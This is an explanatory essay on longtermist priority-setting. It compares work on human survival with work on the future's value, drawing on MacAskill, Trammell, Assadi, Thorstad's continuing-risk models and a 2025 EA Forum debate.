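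*Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?* describes a model in which policymakers divide a fixed budget among several risks so that another dollar does equal good on each, by their own measure of value. In this model, a donor who cares about the long-term future should look for dangers that matter much more to the donor than to the policymakers. Extinction is not one of these, because it reduces value to zero on both measures. If a badly designed world constitution would destroy 1% of what policymakers care about but 10% of what the donor cares about, the donor's dollar does ten times as much good preventing that as preventing extinction. But real governments do not balance their spending so carefully, so they may leave cheap ways of preventing extinction unfunded.

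The main doubt about work on flourishing is whether it can succeed. A single country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but good rules for settling space would probably need an international agreement. People alive today may also oppose changes that would help future beings but make their own lives worse. MacAskill and Trammell reply that work on engineered pandemics and the danger of AI taking over seemed just as hopeless a decade ago, and there are now dozens of organisations that people can join or support. This shows that an obscure field can grow until it can put money and talent to use, but not how much those organisations have reduced the risk. People are also more likely to remember hopeless-looking fields that grew than those that failed.

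MacAskill and Trammell estimate that non-flourishing is about 100 times as large a problem as non-survival and 10 to 100 times as neglected, but 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. Together, these figures favour work on flourishing by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Yet they claim only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority. This caution seems right, because the figure for difficulty is little more than a guess, and an error in it could reverse the result.

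### Which worlds get saved

The basic model treats S and F as independent, but a world that narrowly avoids destruction may be badly run in other ways. MacAskill and Trammell illustrate this with two equally likely states of the world.

| State of the world | Risk of catastrophe | Value if humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| Well run | 2% | 0.19 |
| Badly run | 38% | 0.01 |

On average the risk is 20% and the value is 0.1, as in the original example. But 95% of the catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so the average value of the futures that prevention would save is only 0.019. Making survival certain would then add about 0.004 instead of 0.02.

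A higher chance of survival could also go with a less valuable future. If powerful AI needs very little computing power, it may arrive sooner and be more dangerous, but the same efficiency would let a surviving civilisation create more value. MacAskill and Trammell think the first effect is stronger, though they admit this is debatable. The calculation also depends on the kind of risk. A large asteroid is as likely to head towards a well-run world as a badly run one, although the well-run world might be better at deflecting it.

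They give another reason to lower the value of survival: somebody else might use the resources that humans leave behind. They think it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually develop civilisation if only humans died out, and they see about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. Mayr would have disagreed with the first estimate, but the evidence is too weak for either side to be confident.

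### Maxipok and the assumption behind it

In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi argue that Maxipok, Bostrom's rule that anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, can lead people to make the future worse. They divide the effect of an action into two parts:

change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

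P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript 0 means doing nothing useful, and the subscript 1 means taking the action. The first term of the sum is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from improving the futures in which we avoid it.

In one thought experiment, small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but its lasting authoritarian control would make the future 5% less valuable. If the future would otherwise be worth 1, removing the risk adds 0.01 and the authoritarian control subtracts 0.05, for a net loss of 0.04. Maxipok still favors the world government because it is based only on the chance of survival. The government would be worth having if the risk it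 removed were more than 5%.

Ignoring the second part makes sense if every future is either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible, and no action can produce anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and consider three arguments for it.

Bostrom has suggested that civilisations above a certain moral standard may all eventually approach the best possible path. MacAskill and Assadi reply with the case of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing moral arguments that could change his mind. His world could then be almost anywhere from terrible to excellent.

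Another argument is that value has an upper limit, and that a fairly ordinary good future would come close to it. Most people would not risk a world of a hundred billion happy people for a tiny chance of something much better. But even if goodness has a limit, the badness of suffering does not seem to. A world of misery ten times as large seems about ten times as bad, so very bad futures would still differ greatly in value.

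According to the third argument, the best use of resources may be more than a thousand times better than almost any other likely use, so any future that misses it is worth almost nothing by comparison. Evidence from human experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but sensations such as brightness grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus. MacAskill and Assadi propose a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life, and three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years of feeling neither good nor bad. Anyone who prefers the ten years must think the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as their own best moments. But people may be unable to imagine the experience they would be turning down.

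### Divided resources and uncertainty

Different groups may control different shares of resources, even if the best use of those resources is vastly better than any other. Suppose a group that uses resources perfectly controls 30% of them and everyone else produces nothing of value, so F is 0.3. Raising the group's share to 31% would raise F to 0.31 without any catastrophe having to occur or be averted. If S is 0.8, this adds 0.008 to S × F, as much as raising the chance of survival by about 2.7 percentage points.

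This objection is strongest if a few large groups divide the resources. If millions of independent groups settled different places, their successes and failures might average out to about the same total whatever people do now. The best available policy could then be to ensure that humanity survives long enough to settle those places, even though the total value would be neither close to zero nor close to the maximum.

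MacAskill and Assadi also appeal to uncertainty. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Dichotomy is true and a 50% chance that the possible values of the future are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They should then think there is a 40% chance that the future is worth between 0.1 and 0.9, so for practical purposes they do not accept Dichotomy.

Someone who doubts a theory might still act as if it were true, because more is at stake if it is. If they give a 10% chance to a theory on which the best future is worth 1,000, and a 90% chance to one on which it is worth 10, the first theory contributes 100 to the expected value and the second only 9. But a 1% chance of a theory on which the best future is worth 100,000 would contribute 1,000, and a more extreme theory could contribute even more. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that this reasoning gives too much weight to extreme views. That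 seems right, but the same objection applies to favouring flourishing mainly because the best futures might be unimaginably good.

### Whether improvements would last

Another argument for maxipok is that extinction is permanent, while most reforms and tyrannies eventually end, so in the very long run perhaps only catastrophes make a difference. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some institutions could become permanent this century. They think this is at least as likely as extinction. Machines with general intelligence could enforce a constitution forever, because they could store exact copies of themselves and check that their goals had not changed. Groups that settled distant star systems might also be able to defend them indefinitely, so the first division of space could last.

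Earlier events could affect which institutions become permanent. A dictator who secures power for ten years might use that time to find ways to keep it for another twenty, and might have the necessary technology by then.

Past states are a poor guide here, because they had rivals and their rulers died. The case for permanence therefore depends on very uncertain predictions about technology and space warfare. If those predictions are wrong, anyone who wants to affect the distant future has reason to focus on the survival of a civilisation of human origin rather than on every kind of existential catastrophe.

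### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Bostrom called Maxipok at best a rule of thumb, not an exact criterion of right action, and a rule of thumb can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. To show that people should abandon Maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi would need a rule that works better in practice.

Forethought's *Against Maxipok* instead proposes working on "grand challenges", which it defines as events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. In the original example, a change that small is equivalent to raising S by 0.08 of a percentage point or F by 0.01 of a point. Nobody can measure either change, but it is easier to tell whether a project makes a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic less likely. Rival countries can also agree to avoid destruction without agreeing on what a good future would be.

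A weaker version of Dichotomy may be enough to make Maxipok useful. If most irreversible mistakes would destroy more than 90% of the future's value, they already count as existential catastrophes, and people who follow Maxipok will try to prevent them. Maxipok fails in cases like the world government, where an action reduces existential risk but does moderate, lasting harm. People who use the rule should therefore check for lasting harm before they follow it. MacAskill and Assadi say that reducing existential risk remains as valuable in absolute terms as before.

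### If survival has little or negative expected value

MacAskill and Trammell assume that F, the expected value of the future if humanity survives, is positive. If F is only 0.001, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 100% adds 0.0002 to expected value. If F is −0.1, the same change lowers expected value from −0.08 to −0.1. F could be negative even if most possible futures are good. For example, a 95% chance of a future worth 0.05 and a 5% chance of one worth −1 give an expected value of −0.0025.

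Writers disagree about whether F is positive. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz defended the hopeful view in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), while Jacy Reese Anthis was more doubtful in *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022). One reason for hope is that many people want happiness for its own sake, but very few want suffering for its own sake. However, suffering, such as lameness in farmed chickens, can also be a by-product of something else people want.

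The theory that goodness has an upper limit and badness does not leads to a much more extreme result. MacAskill and Assadi estimate that a civilisation could reach about 10²² star systems. If one good solar system is close to the limit of goodness, but badness keeps growing as misery spreads, even a 1 in 10²² chance that someone fills all those systems with misery could make survival bad in expectation. They use this result as an objection to the theory, not as an argument for extinction. People often adopt an upper limit to avoid basing their decisions on tiny chances of enormous gains, so it would be odd for them to base those decisions on tiny chances of enormous losses.

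Some people argue for survival on the grounds that future people could end a bad future, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. This is a good reason to survive if those who suffer have some power over what happens, but farmed chickens have no say in how they are treated, and people under a permanent tyranny could be similarly powerless.

A negative F would not justify killing anyone or making a catastrophe more likely. John Salter, who thinks the future is bad on average, argued in an online discussion that it would be hard to increase the risk without breaking good rules against lying and killing. But someone who is unsure whether F is positive has more reason to work on improving it. An extra point of F adds 0.008 when S is 0.8, whether F starts above or below zero, while an extra point of S helps only if F is positive.

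### Thorstad on continuing risk

The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether survival work is as valuable as its supporters think, even if future lives are good. In *High risk, low reward* he begins with a model in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) / r

The future is worth four times as much as one century if the extinction risk is 20% per century, and 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1%.

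Now suppose that people reduce this century's risk by a tenth and do not affect later risks. The gain is 0.1v whether the risk falls from 20% to 18% or from 2% to 1.8%, so the same proportional cut is no more valuable when the risk is high. The cut is then more likely to save the future, but that future is likely to be shorter.

Thorstad also considers a future that improves. In the table, value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, or to the square of that number.

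| Risk per century | Gain if value is constant | Gain if value grows steadily | Gain if value grows with the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 0.5v | 4.5v |
| 2% | 0.1v | 5v | 495v |
| 0.2% | 0.1v | 50v | 49,950v |
| 0.02% | 0.1v | 500v | About 5 million v |

Only people who expect low continuing risk should therefore think a 10% cut in risk is enormously valuable. Thorstad finds this awkward for writers who stress both how dangerous the present is and how much good we could do by making it safer. If every century has the same value, v, and carries a 20% risk, even reducing the risk by a tenth in every future century adds only about 0.56v.

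### How other risks change the cost of saving lives

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, makes a related criticism of Bostrom. Bostrom imagined 10¹⁶ future lives over a billion years, and calculated that reducing existential risk by one-millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad points out that if this reduction applies to the total risk over the billion years, it may be very large. Even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long requires an average risk of no more than about two in a million per century.

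Thorstad also re-examines a 2017 study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, which considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. The study left out other dangers that might destroy humanity anyway. The table shows how the estimates from one of its three models change when Thorstad adds these dangers.

| Assumption | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
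| No other risks, and biological risk falls in every century | $18–50 |
| Total risk of 20% per century, and biological risk falls in every century | $7,100–20,000 |
| Total risk of 20% per century, and biological risk falls only in this century | $35,000–100,000 |

Thorstad uses about $100 per year of life as the cost for the best global health charities. On his revised figures, the biological programme looks much worse than those charities. If the total risk is 1% per century, however, the cost in the second row falls back to $18–50, so the result depends heavily on how dangerous the future is.

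### Whether the danger will pass

The main way to avoid Thorstad's conclusion is to argue that we live in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will end if humanity survives it. For example, better medical detection might stop new diseases, and settlements on other planets might survive a disaster on Earth. Thorstad thinks there is too little evidence for this hypothesis.

Reducing the risk of extinction this century is worth more the sooner the perilous period ends. Suppose the risk is 20% per century during that period and 0.1% afterwards, and let v be the value of one century. If the period ends after this century, reducing this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth about 20v. If the period lasts five centuries, the same reduction is worth about 8v, and if it lasts twenty, about 0.4v.

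Still, the hypothesis can matter even if it is improbable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% per century after this one, and otherwise it stays at 20% forever. The expected gain is about 2v, roughly twenty times the gain in the constant-risk model. With the same chance of a fall to one in a million per century, the expected gain would be about 2,000v. Thorstad is right that people who claim enormous value for survival work must defend a hopeful view of later centuries, but they may only need to show a modest chance that it is true.

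Continuing risk also makes lasting improvements less valuable, because they end when humanity does. MacAskill and Trammell therefore leave later risk out of their comparison. If this century's risk is 20%, for example, the comparison is between reducing it by a tenth, to 18%, and making every century, including this one, 10% better.

| Risk in each later century | Gain from reducing this century's risk by a tenth | Gain from making every century 10% better |
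|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 0.4v |
| 1% | 2v | 8v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 80v |

The improvement is worth four times as much in every row. MacAskill's reply to Thorstad therefore works for the choice between survival and flourishing, provided that the improvement lasts as long as humanity does. It does not help with the choice between either of them and curing people who are ill now, because high continuing risk lowers the value of both long-term options.

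Reducing the risk in later centuries is a third option. MacAskill thinks this would mostly involve wiser people and better institutions, so it would resemble work on flourishing. But independent settlements in space could also reduce long-term risk without making people wiser.

### The 2025 debate

In March 2025 the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement, held a week-long debate on whether further work should go to reducing the chance of "our extinction" or to increasing the value of futures where we survive. *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) lists essays on both sides, including one by MacAskill. The participants chose to take part and mostly belonged to one movement, so their votes are evidence of what interested people in that movement thought, not of which side was right.

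Several participants in *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025) favoured raising the chance of survival for practical reasons. Tremlett, who ran the discussion, doubted that people could reliably improve the long-term future by other means. He was also uneasy about shaping it according to present values, because visions of the future that he would have accepted a century ago would probably seem bad to him today. Another participant, Buck, thought that improving good futures was probably more important but much harder.

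Derek Shiller took the other side, arguing that people in general already have reason to worry about extinction, but few are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future. Another participant replied that nearly every political movement tries to steer society in a better direction. Shiller answered that these movements mostly assume the world will keep working as it has for the past 50 years. David Mathers wrote that he had no idea which side was right.

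They also disagreed about what they were voting on, so some may have been answering different questions. The organisers defined "our" as covering all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so it would not count as extinction if machines killed every human and then flourished. William Kiely ignored this definition because he thought it strayed too far from the ordinary meaning. Tremlett suggested counting the machines as survivors only if they had moral value, but Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that people who disagree about value would then disagree about what counts as extinction.

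A forum user called jackva criticised the exercise because few projects predictably help with only one of the two goals, and because discussing such trade-offs in public might alienate possible allies. The first point means that people have to choose between the goals less often. For example, an agreement that prevents a world war could save humanity from extinction and also leave people freer and more willing to cooperate. The trade-off is clearer for projects such as a sealed refuge, which might keep a few thousand people alive through a disaster but do little to improve their descendants' lives.
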